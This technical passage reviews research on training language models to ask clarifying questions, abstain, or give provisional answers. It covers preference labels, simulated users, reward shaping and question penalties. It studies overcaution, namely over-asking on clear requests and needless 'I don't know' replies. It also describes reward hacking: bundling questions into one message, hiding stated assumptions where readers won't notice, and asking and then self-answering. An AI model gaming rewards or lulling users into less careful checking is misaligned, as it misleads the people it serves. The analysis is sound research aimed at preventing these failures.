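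The double-turn labels came from checking final answers against the accepted ones, which the single-turn reward model couldn't do. Some of the gain may come from that check rather than from looking ahead.

The simulated users also had access to the answers they were supposedly looking for. When Llama 2 was trained with double-turn labels and always asked a clarifying question, its F1 on unambiguous questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3, although those questions had nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions generally help models recall answers, but hints from the simulated users could also explain the gain. If a model asked "Do you mean before or after 1950?" about the first Soviet atomic test, a simulated user working from the answer, 29 August 1949, would say "before". A real user might not know. The researchers discarded replies that contained the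 answer, but that filter wouldn't catch this kind of hint.

The version that chooses whether to ask improved on direct answering by only 3.2 to 4.3 points. With Llama 2, it answered 44% of questions directly. A direct answer counted as appropriate if the question was unambiguous and the model's own answer was right. By that standard, its choices were correct 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a system that asked equally often but at random. Yet its F1 was only 0.9 points higher than with random asking, and the gains for Llama 3 and Gemma were 0.6 and 1.0. So the models seem to have learned more from the labels about what to ask than about when to ask.

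### Scoring longer conversations

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun et al., 2024) introduced action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which starts from conversations already labelled with whether the assistant should ask or answer. During training, the model writes its own response to each conversation. If the response takes the wrong action, it becomes the losing half of a preference pair. If it takes the right one, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers. The whole exchange then becomes the winning half if the final answer is good enough and the losing half if it isn't.

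The researchers measured the effect of the simulated continuation on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables. With 50 training conversations, the continuation raised the score for answers given after a clarifying question from 50.1 to 57.2, but the score for choosing correctly between asking and answering rose only from 81.4 to 82.2. In a database task, ACT produced the right result 43.6% of the time after training on 50 conversations, compared with 21.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, the results were 52.3% and 51.0%, so the method helps most when data is scarce.

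ACT takes the correct action from the dataset's labels, so a direct answer to a request labelled ambiguous is always the rejected response, even if it would have served the user well. In one PACIFIC example, a user asks for a company's total liabilities without giving a year. The fine-tuned model replies "$909", the 2019 figure, and the ACT model asks which year. The table given to both models also had the 2018 figure, $1,305. "$909 in 2019; tell me if you need 2018" would have been a good provisional answer, but ACT would have trained the model against it.

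CollabLLM doesn't need labels for the right action. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply *m* by simulating how the conversation might continue:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *g* is the user's goal, *f* is a simulated continuation, and *R\** scores the entire conversation. The score combines task success with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and the amount of compute used.

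One of their examples tests the single-turn argument. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not request. The other first asks about the user's preferences. A language model judging only the immediate reply rated the code higher, while the look-ahead reward was much higher for the questions. This is only one case, rated by a model, but it provides the comparison that the AmbigQA experiment left out.

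The code came with the remark that the user "may need to adjust the function", which is an empty hedge because it doesn't mention the removed words. The simulated user later objected to the assumptions, and the final program was still wrong. The researchers didn't try a reply that gave the code and stated both assumptions.

Across three simulated tasks, CollabLLM did better than the same Llama model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. Its code passed the tests 13.0% of the time versus 11.0%, and its maths answers were right 16.5% of the time versus 12.5%. In a study with 201 people writing documents, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

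CollabLLM also asked more questions when nothing was unclear. On Abg-CoQA, a reading-comprehension test it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. The difference between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so it got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

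Later methods give more specific feedback on each question. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) generates ten conversations for each task and simulated person, then trains the model to prefer the best over the worst. It reports a 9.32% improvement over earlier work that learned only from the best conversations. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) scores every question separately, by how much missing information it recovers and how well the conversation is expected to end afterwards.

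Suppose a user who writes "Help me work on this article" wants a summary in five bullet points about the economic implications, and each detail recovered adds 0.1 to a question's score. Asking what to do and in what format recovers two details, and if conversations that continue from there average 0.8, the question scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. Asking only about the focus recovers one detail and might score 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Asking who wrote the article recovers nothing, so it scores the average future value of the useful questions, 0.75, minus a small penalty for the wasted turn.

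Seven existing models asked a follow-up question on fewer than 11% of the underspecified real queries they were tested on. After training, a Qwen model recovered missing information on more than 88% of the benchmark's vague requests, and the researchers report that it did not over-ask on complete ones. But the benchmark treats asking as the correct response to every vague request, so it counts a provisional answer as a failure.

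Scoring later turns doesn't by itself prevent a model from exploiting the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scored each of a policy's replies to a simulated user, and the average score was the reward. The policy still learned tricks that scored well, including asking several questions in one message. Simulating more turns helps only if the score depends on what the user finally gets.

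Labels based on the final outcome can also penalize the wrong turn. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even after fine-tuning had taught models when to ask, answering correctly after the user's reply remained the bottleneck. A good question followed by a poor answer gets a low score, and training then discourages the question. Zhang, Knox and Choi reduced this problem by using a separate model for the final answers. When they merged it with the model that asks questions, F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

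### How simulated users differ from people

All these labels depend on how closely the simulated users behave like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

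The simulators were wordier, politer and more forgiving than humans. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the human ones, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators tended to volunteer order numbers and other details at the start. When something went wrong, they often tried another approach instead of complaining. They also gave higher ratings, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings exceeding the human ones by 18% of the scale.

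These differences could bias preference labels in either direction. A user who patiently answers every question makes asking look better than it is. A user who supplies all the details in the first message makes asking look unnecessary. A user who overlooks a wrong assumption and still gives a high rating makes silent commitments look harmless.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing conversations. They grouped conversations by user behaviour and measured how far each simulator's mix of behaviours was from the real mix, on a scale where 0 means identical. Two sets of real users differed by about 0.02 or 0.03, while the closest simulators differed from real users by about 0.25 in coding and 0.41 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest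 to real users in coding, produced too many thanks and greetings and too few terse commands. But it rejected proposals and corrected errors about as often as people did, which is encouraging for labels that depend on corrections, although the study didn't check whether it caught the same errors.

Combining simulators that behave differently narrowed the gap slightly. The coding figure was 0.226 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together, compared with 0.246 for Gemini alone. Prompting a simulator to act more like a person is less reliable. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

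A simulator that makes tasks harder isn't necessarily more realistic. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants performed substantially worse with user models trained on real conversations, which exposed weaknesses that hadn't shown up with cooperative simulators. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested one such model, UserLM-8B, it scored only 62.0 on their index. They attribute the assistant's low success rate with UserLM-8B to that model's trouble following complicated instructions.

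### Extending the labels to provisional answers

The double-turn method would probably train a model not to give provisional answers. It scores direct answers by exact match, so "Aileen Quinn, if you mean the 1982 film" would count as wrong for all three users because of the extra words. Even if a program extracted the name, the response would only tie with one that assumed the 1982 film without saying so, since users can't reply to an answer. CollabLLM comes closer because its simulated users can correct assumptions, but they can see the goal whether or not the assistant states its assumption.

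No published study appears to have built preference labels around whether users notice an assumption. The following procedure is therefore a proposal:

1. Give each simulated user one interpretation, in proportion to how many real users would mean it.
2. If the response follows a different interpretation, decide at random whether the user notices, using rates measured with people for that kind of response.
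3. If the user notices, have the simulator write a correction and have the policy answer again.
4. Check the last answer against the user's interpretation, and subtract the effort of reading, replying and correcting.

A program should make the decision in the second step, because a language model with the intended meaning in its prompt would catch too many errors. The language model can still write the correction.

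The table applies the procedure to the three Annie users. It reuses the invented noticing rates (30% for a silent commitment, 90% for a stated assumption) and penalties (0.2 for a correction, 0.1 for a question, 0.01 for stating the assumption) from the earlier comparison. The model still can't answer the question for the 1999 film, so a user who tells it they meant that film incurs the correction penalty and still gets no answer.

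| Response | Equal numbers of users | 70% mean 1982, 10% mean 1999, 20% mean 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | 0.393 | 0.742 |
| Provisional answer | 0.503 | 0.816 |
| Question about the year | 0.567 | 0.800 |

The provisional answer scores higher than the silent commitment in both columns, so that pair gets a clear label. Its ranking against the question depends on how many users mean each film. Zhang, Knox and Choi create one user for every accepted answer, which weights the answers equally, as in the first column. AmbigQA's accepted answers include unlikely ones, so equal weights probably favour questions too much. In the second column, the provisional answer scores only 0.016 higher than the question, so it would be safer to leave that pair out.

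Keeping each simulated user's interpretation fixed seems reasonable for short conversations. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains models to help people work out what they want, and in its user study, users genuinely reversed an earlier preference in only 4 of 75 conversations.

User satisfaction can be a misleading label. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it violated one of their requirements. They also reported higher satisfaction. A label based on satisfaction would therefore reward the assistant for making people less careful. The procedure should record satisfaction separately and count a wrong answer as wrong even if the user is happy with it. It should also assume that users are less likely to notice mistakes after answering a clarifying question.

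The policy may also learn to exploit the noticing rates. If every response with a stated assumption gets a rate of 90%, the policy can put the assumption at the end of a long answer, where few people will read it, and still get the reward. The developer should measure separate rates for assumptions at the start and the end, and for short and long answers. As training changes the policy's wording, the developer should show some of the new responses to people and measure the rates again.

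People should also judge the finished assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants with different simulators and has people compare them in use. A developer could do the same with two assistants, one trained on labels that use the measured noticing rates and the other on labels that use a single rate for both silent and stated assumptions. If the measured rates matter, people using the first assistant should catch more of its wrong guesses and get the answer they need more often.

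## Setting rewards for asking and abstaining, and penalties for overuse

Preference labels only rank responses, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. A developer therefore has to decide how much a model should gain or lose for asking a question or saying "I don't know". If the reward for asking is too small, the model rarely asks, and if it is too large, the model asks even when the request is clear. Most of the evidence compares asking or abstaining with plain answering. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) comes closest to including provisional answers, because it accepts replies such as "if you meant the raven, ...".

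### Why the price of a question has to be real

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to steer what training produces. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which added terms are safe, in the sense that the best policy under the new reward is also the best under the old one. A safe term is a difference in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the state before action *a*, *s'* is the state after it, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In a conversation, the state is everything said so far. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, but in short conversations it is usually 1.

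With γ at 1, the potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If all finished conversations have a potential of 0, the added terms sum to −Φ(start). This sum is the same for every conversation that begins with the same request, whatever the assistant does, so the ranking of policies can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added term without this form changes the best policy in some task.

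A flat penalty per question does not have this form, because the total penalty depends on how many questions the assistant asks. At 0.1 per question, a conversation with two questions loses 0.2 and one with none loses nothing. A developer could define a potential that falls by 0.1 with each question, but the formula would then add back the full 0.2 to the two-question conversation when the assistant gave its final answer.

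The penalty therefore helps determine which policy is best. In the Louisville example, suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the user can't correct a wrong one. Asking is then better than answering whenever the chance of guessing the right team is below 1 minus the penalty. That threshold is 0.9 with a penalty of 0.1 and 0.6 with a penalty of 0.4. A developer who raises the penalty to 0.4 because the model asks too often is treating a question as equivalent to a 40% risk of a wrong answer. Few users would agree, so the penalty should reflect how much a question inconveniences them.

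Rewarding useful information can count the same benefit twice. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, point out that the differences in the value-of-information rule also cancel when summed over a conversation, leaving the final result minus a constant. A reward for the final result therefore already includes the value of every question. If a developer rewards each question's value separately as well, the result counts twice while the penalty for asking counts once, which has the same effect as halving the penalty.

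### Abstaining when a fact is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small Qwen model to recognise problems that have no answer as written. One of their examples defines *x* by an equation and then asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The model should say "I don't know" and point out that *y* is undefined.

They used GRPO with the following rewards, plus a point for correct formatting:

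| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without naming what is missing | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", naming what is missing | −1 | 1 (0.3 + 0.7) |

A second model judges whether the explanation matches a reference. The −1 penalty is meant to stop the model being trained from abstaining on everything, and Liang and colleagues tested it by training with weaker penalties.

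| Model | Right on answerable questions | False "I don't know" | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains and names what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Penalty 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning or the examples before it | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

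Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model said "I don't know" to more than a third of them. The reward values explain why. Suppose the model gets 70% of answerable questions right and, when it abstains on an unanswerable one, names the missing fact correctly 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.86. With no penalty, abstaining earns more than answering once the chance that a question is unanswerable exceeds 45%. This threshold rises to 58% with a penalty of −0.5 and 66% with −1. On hard problems, where the model would be right only 10% of the time, the threshold without a penalty is only about 10%.

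The strongest penalty did better than a penalty of −0.5 in every column. It also produced more abstention on unanswerable questions, although a stronger penalty should reduce abstention there if it has any effect. The differences of four or five points in the last two columns may just be variation between training runs.

Liang and colleagues conclude that their training preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the untrained model. But a model trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right (last row), so learning to abstain seems to have lowered accuracy on them by about ten points.

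Removing the reward for naming what is missing lowered the rate in the last column modestly, from 55.1% to 50.2%. Most of the model's skill at naming what is missing came from an earlier stage, in which it imitated about 4,600 worked examples. When the researchers skipped this stage, the model still abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but named the missing fact in only 8.5%. A developer who wants more provisional answers should probably also begin with examples.

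Liang and colleagues explicitly exclude requests whose meaning is unclear, so their results apply to missing facts, not ambiguous intent. Their reward table has a flaw that would matter in both cases, though. On a hard question that has an answer, admitting ignorance scores −1 and a wrong guess scores 0, so the model scores higher by guessing.

### Paying for questions about ambiguous requests

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) studied ambiguous intent. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two terms to a reward for the final answer, one for what to ask and one for when to ask. They tested it mainly on PACIFIC, the conversations about financial tables mentioned earlier. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

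The first term measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning, estimates the probability of the correct answer *y\** with and without the reply:

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it})$$

Suppose the user's reply "2019" raises the probability of the right figure from 0.2 to 0.6. The log probability rises by log 3, or about 1.1, and the method multiplies this gain by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.33. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeats the request, the probability stays at 0.2 and the reward is zero.

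The second term is a bonus that depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues removed each term in turn. Answer quality in this table is a word-overlap score from 0 to 1.

| Version | Answer quality | Answer quality after a question | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
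|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Without the bonus, the model would hardly ever ask questions. It asked none before reinforcement learning, and the information term can't reward a question that never occurs. That term is also centred on the average for the questions in the same group, so it ranks questions against one another but doesn't reward asking in general.

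The information term keeps the model from asking empty questions just to collect the bonus. The effect is clearest in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. It learned to ask questions at about the same rate with or without the term, but without it, the quality of its answers after a question fell to nearly zero. Freezing the copy that scores the questions also matters. When the model being trained scored its own questions, it asked questions on only 23.3% of ambiguous requests, and answer quality after a question fell to 0.359.

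Li and colleagues give no bonus for not asking about a clear request, so that only a question about an ambiguous request can earn a positive bonus. This asymmetry halves the penalty for needless questions. Adding the same amount to every response in a GRPO group has no effect, so only the gap between the bonuses for asking and not asking matters, and that gap is 0.6 on ambiguous requests but 0.3 on clear ones. A symmetric bonus might have reduced over-asking, but the researchers didn't test one.

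Asking questions on 26% of clear requests produces many needless questions, because clear requests are far more common than ambiguous ones. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests, the model would ask questions on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. Roughly three in five of its questions would be needless. The same method did much better with a Gemma model, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. A bonus that works for one model may therefore work badly for another.

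The best size of bonus is unclear. Answer quality was 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. The largest bonus also led to fewer questions than the middle one, the opposite of what one would expect. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for much of the pattern.

CIGAsk would train a model not to give provisional answers. Suppose the right figure is $73,260 and the model replies "73,260 for 2019; tell me if you need 2018". Only one of the nine words matches the reference, so the reply scores 0.2, and the penalty for not asking lowers that to −0.1. A correct guess that doesn't mention the ambiguity scores 0.7.

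Fixing the word-overlap score wouldn't be enough. With the invented values used earlier, a provisional answer is worth at most 0.99 and a question 0.90. The bonus changes these to 0.69 and 1.20, so asking scores higher on every request labelled ambiguous, even when one interpretation is 99% likely and the question isn't worth asking.

### How much over-asking costs

In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to ask the user questions while it reasons, a method they call Proactive Interactive Reasoning (PIR). They measured how often each model chose the right action on Abg-CoQA, the reading-comprehension test on which CollabLLM also over-asked.

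| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Answers directly when clear | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIR | 49.48% | 70.52% | 60.00% |
| GPT-4o | 15.44% | 95.60% | 55.52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.26% | 90.40% | 53.33% |

PIR has the better average, but that average weights ambiguous and clear questions equally. Li and colleagues report that about 22% of Abg-CoQA questions are ambiguous. With that mix, PIR would choose the right action about 66% of the time and GPT-4o about 78%. Per 100 questions, PIR would ask for clarification on about 7.5 more ambiguous questions than GPT-4o and about 19.6 more clear ones.

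Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the model does when it doesn't ask. Under the earlier invented penalties, with two equally likely interpretations, asking scores 0.90, a provisional answer 0.85 and a silent commitment 0.62, while a needless question loses 0.1. If the model would otherwise commit silently, the extra questions roughly break even, gaining about 2.1 points on the ambiguous requests and losing about 2.0 on the clear ones. The gain falls to about 0.4 if it would otherwise give a provisional answer, and the loss stays the same.

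PIR's reward helps to explain the over-asking:

$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{right answer, no question} \\ S\,(1 + E \cdot H) & \text{right answer after asking} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

*S* is a base score, *H* is another model's rating from 0 to 1 of how helpful the questions were, and *E* falls from 1 after one question to 0 after the maximum number. A right answer after one very helpful question therefore gets twice the reward of a right answer given directly, and a right answer after three questions can get 1.5 times as much. The reward is higher for asking whenever the rating is above zero and the maximum hasn't been reached, although Chen and colleagues expected it to encourage direct answers to clear requests. The simulated conversations also began with deliberately vague requests, so the model had little chance to learn when a question was unnecessary.

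The efficiency term reduced the number of questions. On maths problems, a reward for helpfulness alone led to 2.63 turns per conversation, compared with 1.80 for the full reward. A reward for efficiency alone shortened conversations too much, and accuracy fell from 32.7% to 25.1%.

In a blind comparison, eight members of the research group preferred PIR to the original reasoning model 52% of the time and the original 20% of the time. Every problem had a missing premise, so the comparison doesn't show how people react to needless questions.

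Ellinger and Groh found a similar shift after training with DPO. In their test, a short conversation mentions a few things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user then asks "Why can it fly?" "It" could be the helicopter or the owl. In the clear version, only one thing mentioned can fly.

A Llama model handled 13.5% of the ambiguous conversations acceptably before training and 96.5% afterwards, when it asked a question in 60% of them and gave a conditional or hedged reply in 36%. After training, it also asked and hedged markedly more often in the clear conversations. The number of "correct" replies there barely changed because the scoring counts any question as correct, so it can't detect over-asking.

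The training data suggests two causes. First, only 9 of the 1,388 preference pairs came from clear conversations, so the model saw very few cases in which a plain answer was best. Second, under the study's scoring rules, nearly all the rejected responses must have been plain answers that left out one of the possible meanings. The model seems to have learned from these to avoid plain answers. After training, it gave them in under 4% of ambiguous conversations, even though about half of the preferred responses were plain answers that covered both meanings.

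Ellinger and Groh recommend adding more unambiguous conversations. Some pairs should also rank a plain answer above a needless question, so that plain answers aren't always rejected.

### Why over-asking disappeared in one study

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) reports much better results from a simpler reward. The model has to identify the item a shopper refers to with a phrase such as "that jacket". A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and each question subtracts 0.1. Before training, the model asked questions in 51.9% of the clear cases and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It would have scored higher by never asking. After training with any of four methods, the models asked in nearly every ambiguous case and almost no clear ones.

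Deciding whether to ask is unusually easy in this task. The model receives a list of the items the shopper could mean, and the list has only one item when the request is clear, so the model can decide by checking the list's length. Imitating a perfect policy on just 150 examples was nearly enough to teach this.

The rewards also favor asking over guessing. With two possible interpretations, a guess is worth 0 on average, while a question that identifies the right one is worth 0.9. The scripted shopper always gives an exact answer, so a sensible question never fails. Real requests don't come with a list of interpretations, and real people give vague replies.

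Deciding when to stop asking was harder. In cases that needed two questions, models trained with GRPO asked exactly two 70% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the imitation-trained model they started from. Partway through training, the model in one of the five GRPO runs mostly stopped asking a second question. A developer who trained only that model might have blamed the size of the penalty.

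Pranav M R and colleagues found that their model asked too few questions, although their reward did not penalize questions. They hid between 1 and 15 details of an image description and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. During training, the model had to ask one question per hidden detail, unless the user ran out of patience first. Training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% with a patient user.

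When the researchers later let the trained models decide when to stop asking, the models asked too few questions and recovered 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points less than when the number of questions was fixed. Training had never included the decision to stop, so the reward couldn't improve it. A developer whose model asks too few questions should check whether training included this decision before adding a bonus for asking.

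### Rewarding questions that users can answer

A price per question limits how many questions a model asks but doesn't make them better. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a model that questions the user before a separate coding agent starts to fix a software bug. Running the coding agent after every set of questions would have made training too slow, so they scored the questions themselves in four stages:

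1. The bug report doesn't already contain the answers.
2. The questions differ from one another and from those asked about other bugs.
3. The user can answer them, which in practice means that the answers appear in the original, complete report.
4. They ask for information that tends to help the agent succeed, such as error messages.

Each stage contributes a quarter of the reward. A set that fails a stage gets no reward for that stage and doesn't reach the later ones. The order matters because a question that repeats the report is easy to answer, so it would score well in the third stage if the first didn't filter it out.

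| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without stage 3 | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without stage 4 | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking about 40% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to three bugs out of 250, so the reduction in questions is the more important result.

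Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the large drop without stage 3 to unanswerable questions, which they think clutter the agent's instructions. The evidence for this is mixed. The share of questions that the complete report could answer fell only from 37.3% in the full version to 34.1% without that stage. The version trained on examples alone had a higher share, 38.2%, but fixed just 24.2% of bugs.

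In CLARITI, the first three stages score the proportion of questions that are good, and the fourth scores their average importance, so adding a weak question lowers the reward even without a fixed penalty per question. Every test report was missing information, so the results don't show how often CLARITI would question a user whose report was complete.

Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, train that decision separately. Their system answers questions about images. One example is whether a photograph was taken in the first or second half of the year, which may depend on the country. One component learns whether to ask from equal numbers of ambiguous and clear items, and another learns what to ask from ambiguous items only.

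Some of the ambiguous items also contain an extra detail that doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Without these items, the first component could learn to classify every longer request as clear. The same precaution is useful for any training set made by adding missing information to ambiguous requests.

### Choosing the penalties

No study has tested a full set of rewards that includes provisional answers. The following procedure combines the methods above with the value calculation from earlier:

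1. Measure what a question costs users, in units of right answers. If people would accept a 10% higher risk of a wrong answer to avoid a question, the price is 0.1. Measure the cost of corrections and extra reading in the same way.
2. Write out the total reward for each of the six responses, including every bonus, for clear requests and for ambiguous ones with different chances of guessing right. If the best-paid response isn't the best one for the user, change the reward before training.
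3. Let the simulated user correct answers at measured noticing rates, as in the labelling procedure, and have a program extract each answer before scoring it.
4. Train on ambiguous requests together with clear versions of them, and let the model decide when to stop asking.
5. If the model never asks or never states an assumption, start with worked examples. A temporary bonus may also help, but it should fall to zero before training ends, since it changes which policy is best.
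6. Train with no penalty, with the measured price and with a higher one, several times each. Then score every model using the measured price and a realistic mix of requests.

The last step prevents each model from being judged by the penalty it was trained with. Suppose 20% of requests are ambiguous, each with two equally likely interpretations, and the measured loss from asking a question is 0.1. The asking rates below are invented, and the values use the same losses as before.

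| Penalty in training | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Value if it otherwise commits silently | Value if it otherwise gives a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 40% | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 8% | 0.957 | 0.971 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 1% | 0.934 | 0.971 |

If the model picks an interpretation without saying so whenever it doesn't ask, setting the penalty for a question at its measured value gives the best result, and tripling it makes the result much worse. If the model gives provisional answers instead, the two penalties work equally well, because failing to ask a needed question now does little harm. A developer should therefore get provisional answers working before fine-tuning the penalty. If a penalty far from the measured value gives clearly better results, something else is probably wrong, such as a simulated user who is too patient.

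During training, the developer should track how often the model asks and how often it abstains, separately for ambiguous, clear and unanswerable requests, because the overall rate of asking can stay level while more of the questions go to users whose requests don't need them.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Questions increase on clear requests as well as ambiguous ones | Too few clear requests in training, or a bonus larger than the cost of asking | Add clear versions and reduce the bonus |
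| The model asks more, but its later answers don't improve | The reward pays for asking regardless of what the reply adds | Score the final answer or the information gained |
| "I don't know" spreads to hard questions that have answers | No penalty for needless abstention | Add one, and recheck accuracy on answerable questions |
| The model guesses at everything difficult | A wrong answer scores higher than "I don't know" | Lower the score for wrong answers |
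| Several questions appear in one message | The price applies to each message | Charge for each item the user has to supply |
| The model asks a question and answers it itself | The reward counts the question even though the user never replied | Pay only for questions that get a reply |
| The model stops asking too early | Training fixed the number of questions | Let the model choose when to stop during training |
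| Runs with the same settings behave differently | Unstable training | Compare several runs before changing the penalty |
| Provisional answers disappear | Exact-match scoring, a label that demands a question, or no turn for corrections | Extract the answer, remove the label bonus and let the user reply |

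## Training one model to guess, list several answers or ask

A penalty that suits one group of users can be wrong for another. Someone at a desk can skim three answers, but a driver hearing them read aloud has to sit through all three. How the answer reaches the user matters more than how the user asked. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) collected more than 20,000 preference pairs from annotators who could only listen, because long replies and bullet lists don't suit speech. But in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025), people who spoke their questions and read the replies preferred specific, in-depth answers.

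A developer could train a separate model for each setting, much as Pranav M R and colleagues trained one assistant with patient simulated users and another with impatient ones. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) replaces the penalty with a limit on the average number of questions per conversation. Every question in a message counts, so a model can't avoid the limit by bundling them, but the limit is still fixed during training. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that a model trained to imitate ideal decisions makes the same decisions whatever the penalty for a question. Berant and colleagues instead put the penalties in the prompt and train a single model to respond to them.

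### Putting the costs in the prompt

Each training conversation is between two language models, a simulated user and an assistant. The user receives an ambiguous question and one interpretation of it, but passes on only the question. The assistant can ask one clarifying question at most, and then gives either a single answer or a multi-answer. The user takes from the reply whatever answers their interpretation, and a program calculates the reward:

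$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words}$$

Accuracy is the word overlap with the correct answer (F1), from 0 to 100. The penalty is α for each question and β for each word in the final answer. The assistant's prompt gives both numbers. During training, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5.

Suppose a model has both Louisville counts, and the user is equally likely to mean either team. The model can guess "Two", ask which team the user means and then answer in one word, or say "The men's team has two and the women's team has none", which takes 11 words.

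| Cost of a question, cost of a word | Guess | Ask | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0.1 | 49.9 | 79.9 | 98.9 |
| 2, 5 | 45 | 93 | 45 |
| 20, 5 | 45 | 75 | 45 |

Guessing never scores highest here, even when the penalties for questions and words are both high. It beats asking only if a question would raise accuracy by less than α, because one interpretation is much more likely or because the model often doesn't know the answer anyway. If the model were right only 30% of the time when it had the correct interpretation, the scores in the last row would be 10 for guessing, 5 for asking and −25 for listing.

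### Keeping lucky guesses out of the training data

Berant and colleagues ran three rounds of Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) with Gemma 2 9B. In each round, the assistant takes part in many conversations, and the best ones become examples for fine-tuning. The updated model then produces the conversations for the next round.

Simply keeping the conversation with the highest reward would teach the model to guess. The table shows why, with a penalty of 2 per question and 0.7 per word.

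| Assistant's actions | User means the men's team | User means the women's team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "Two" | 99.3 | −0.7 | 49.3 |
| Ask, then answer | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| List both | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 |

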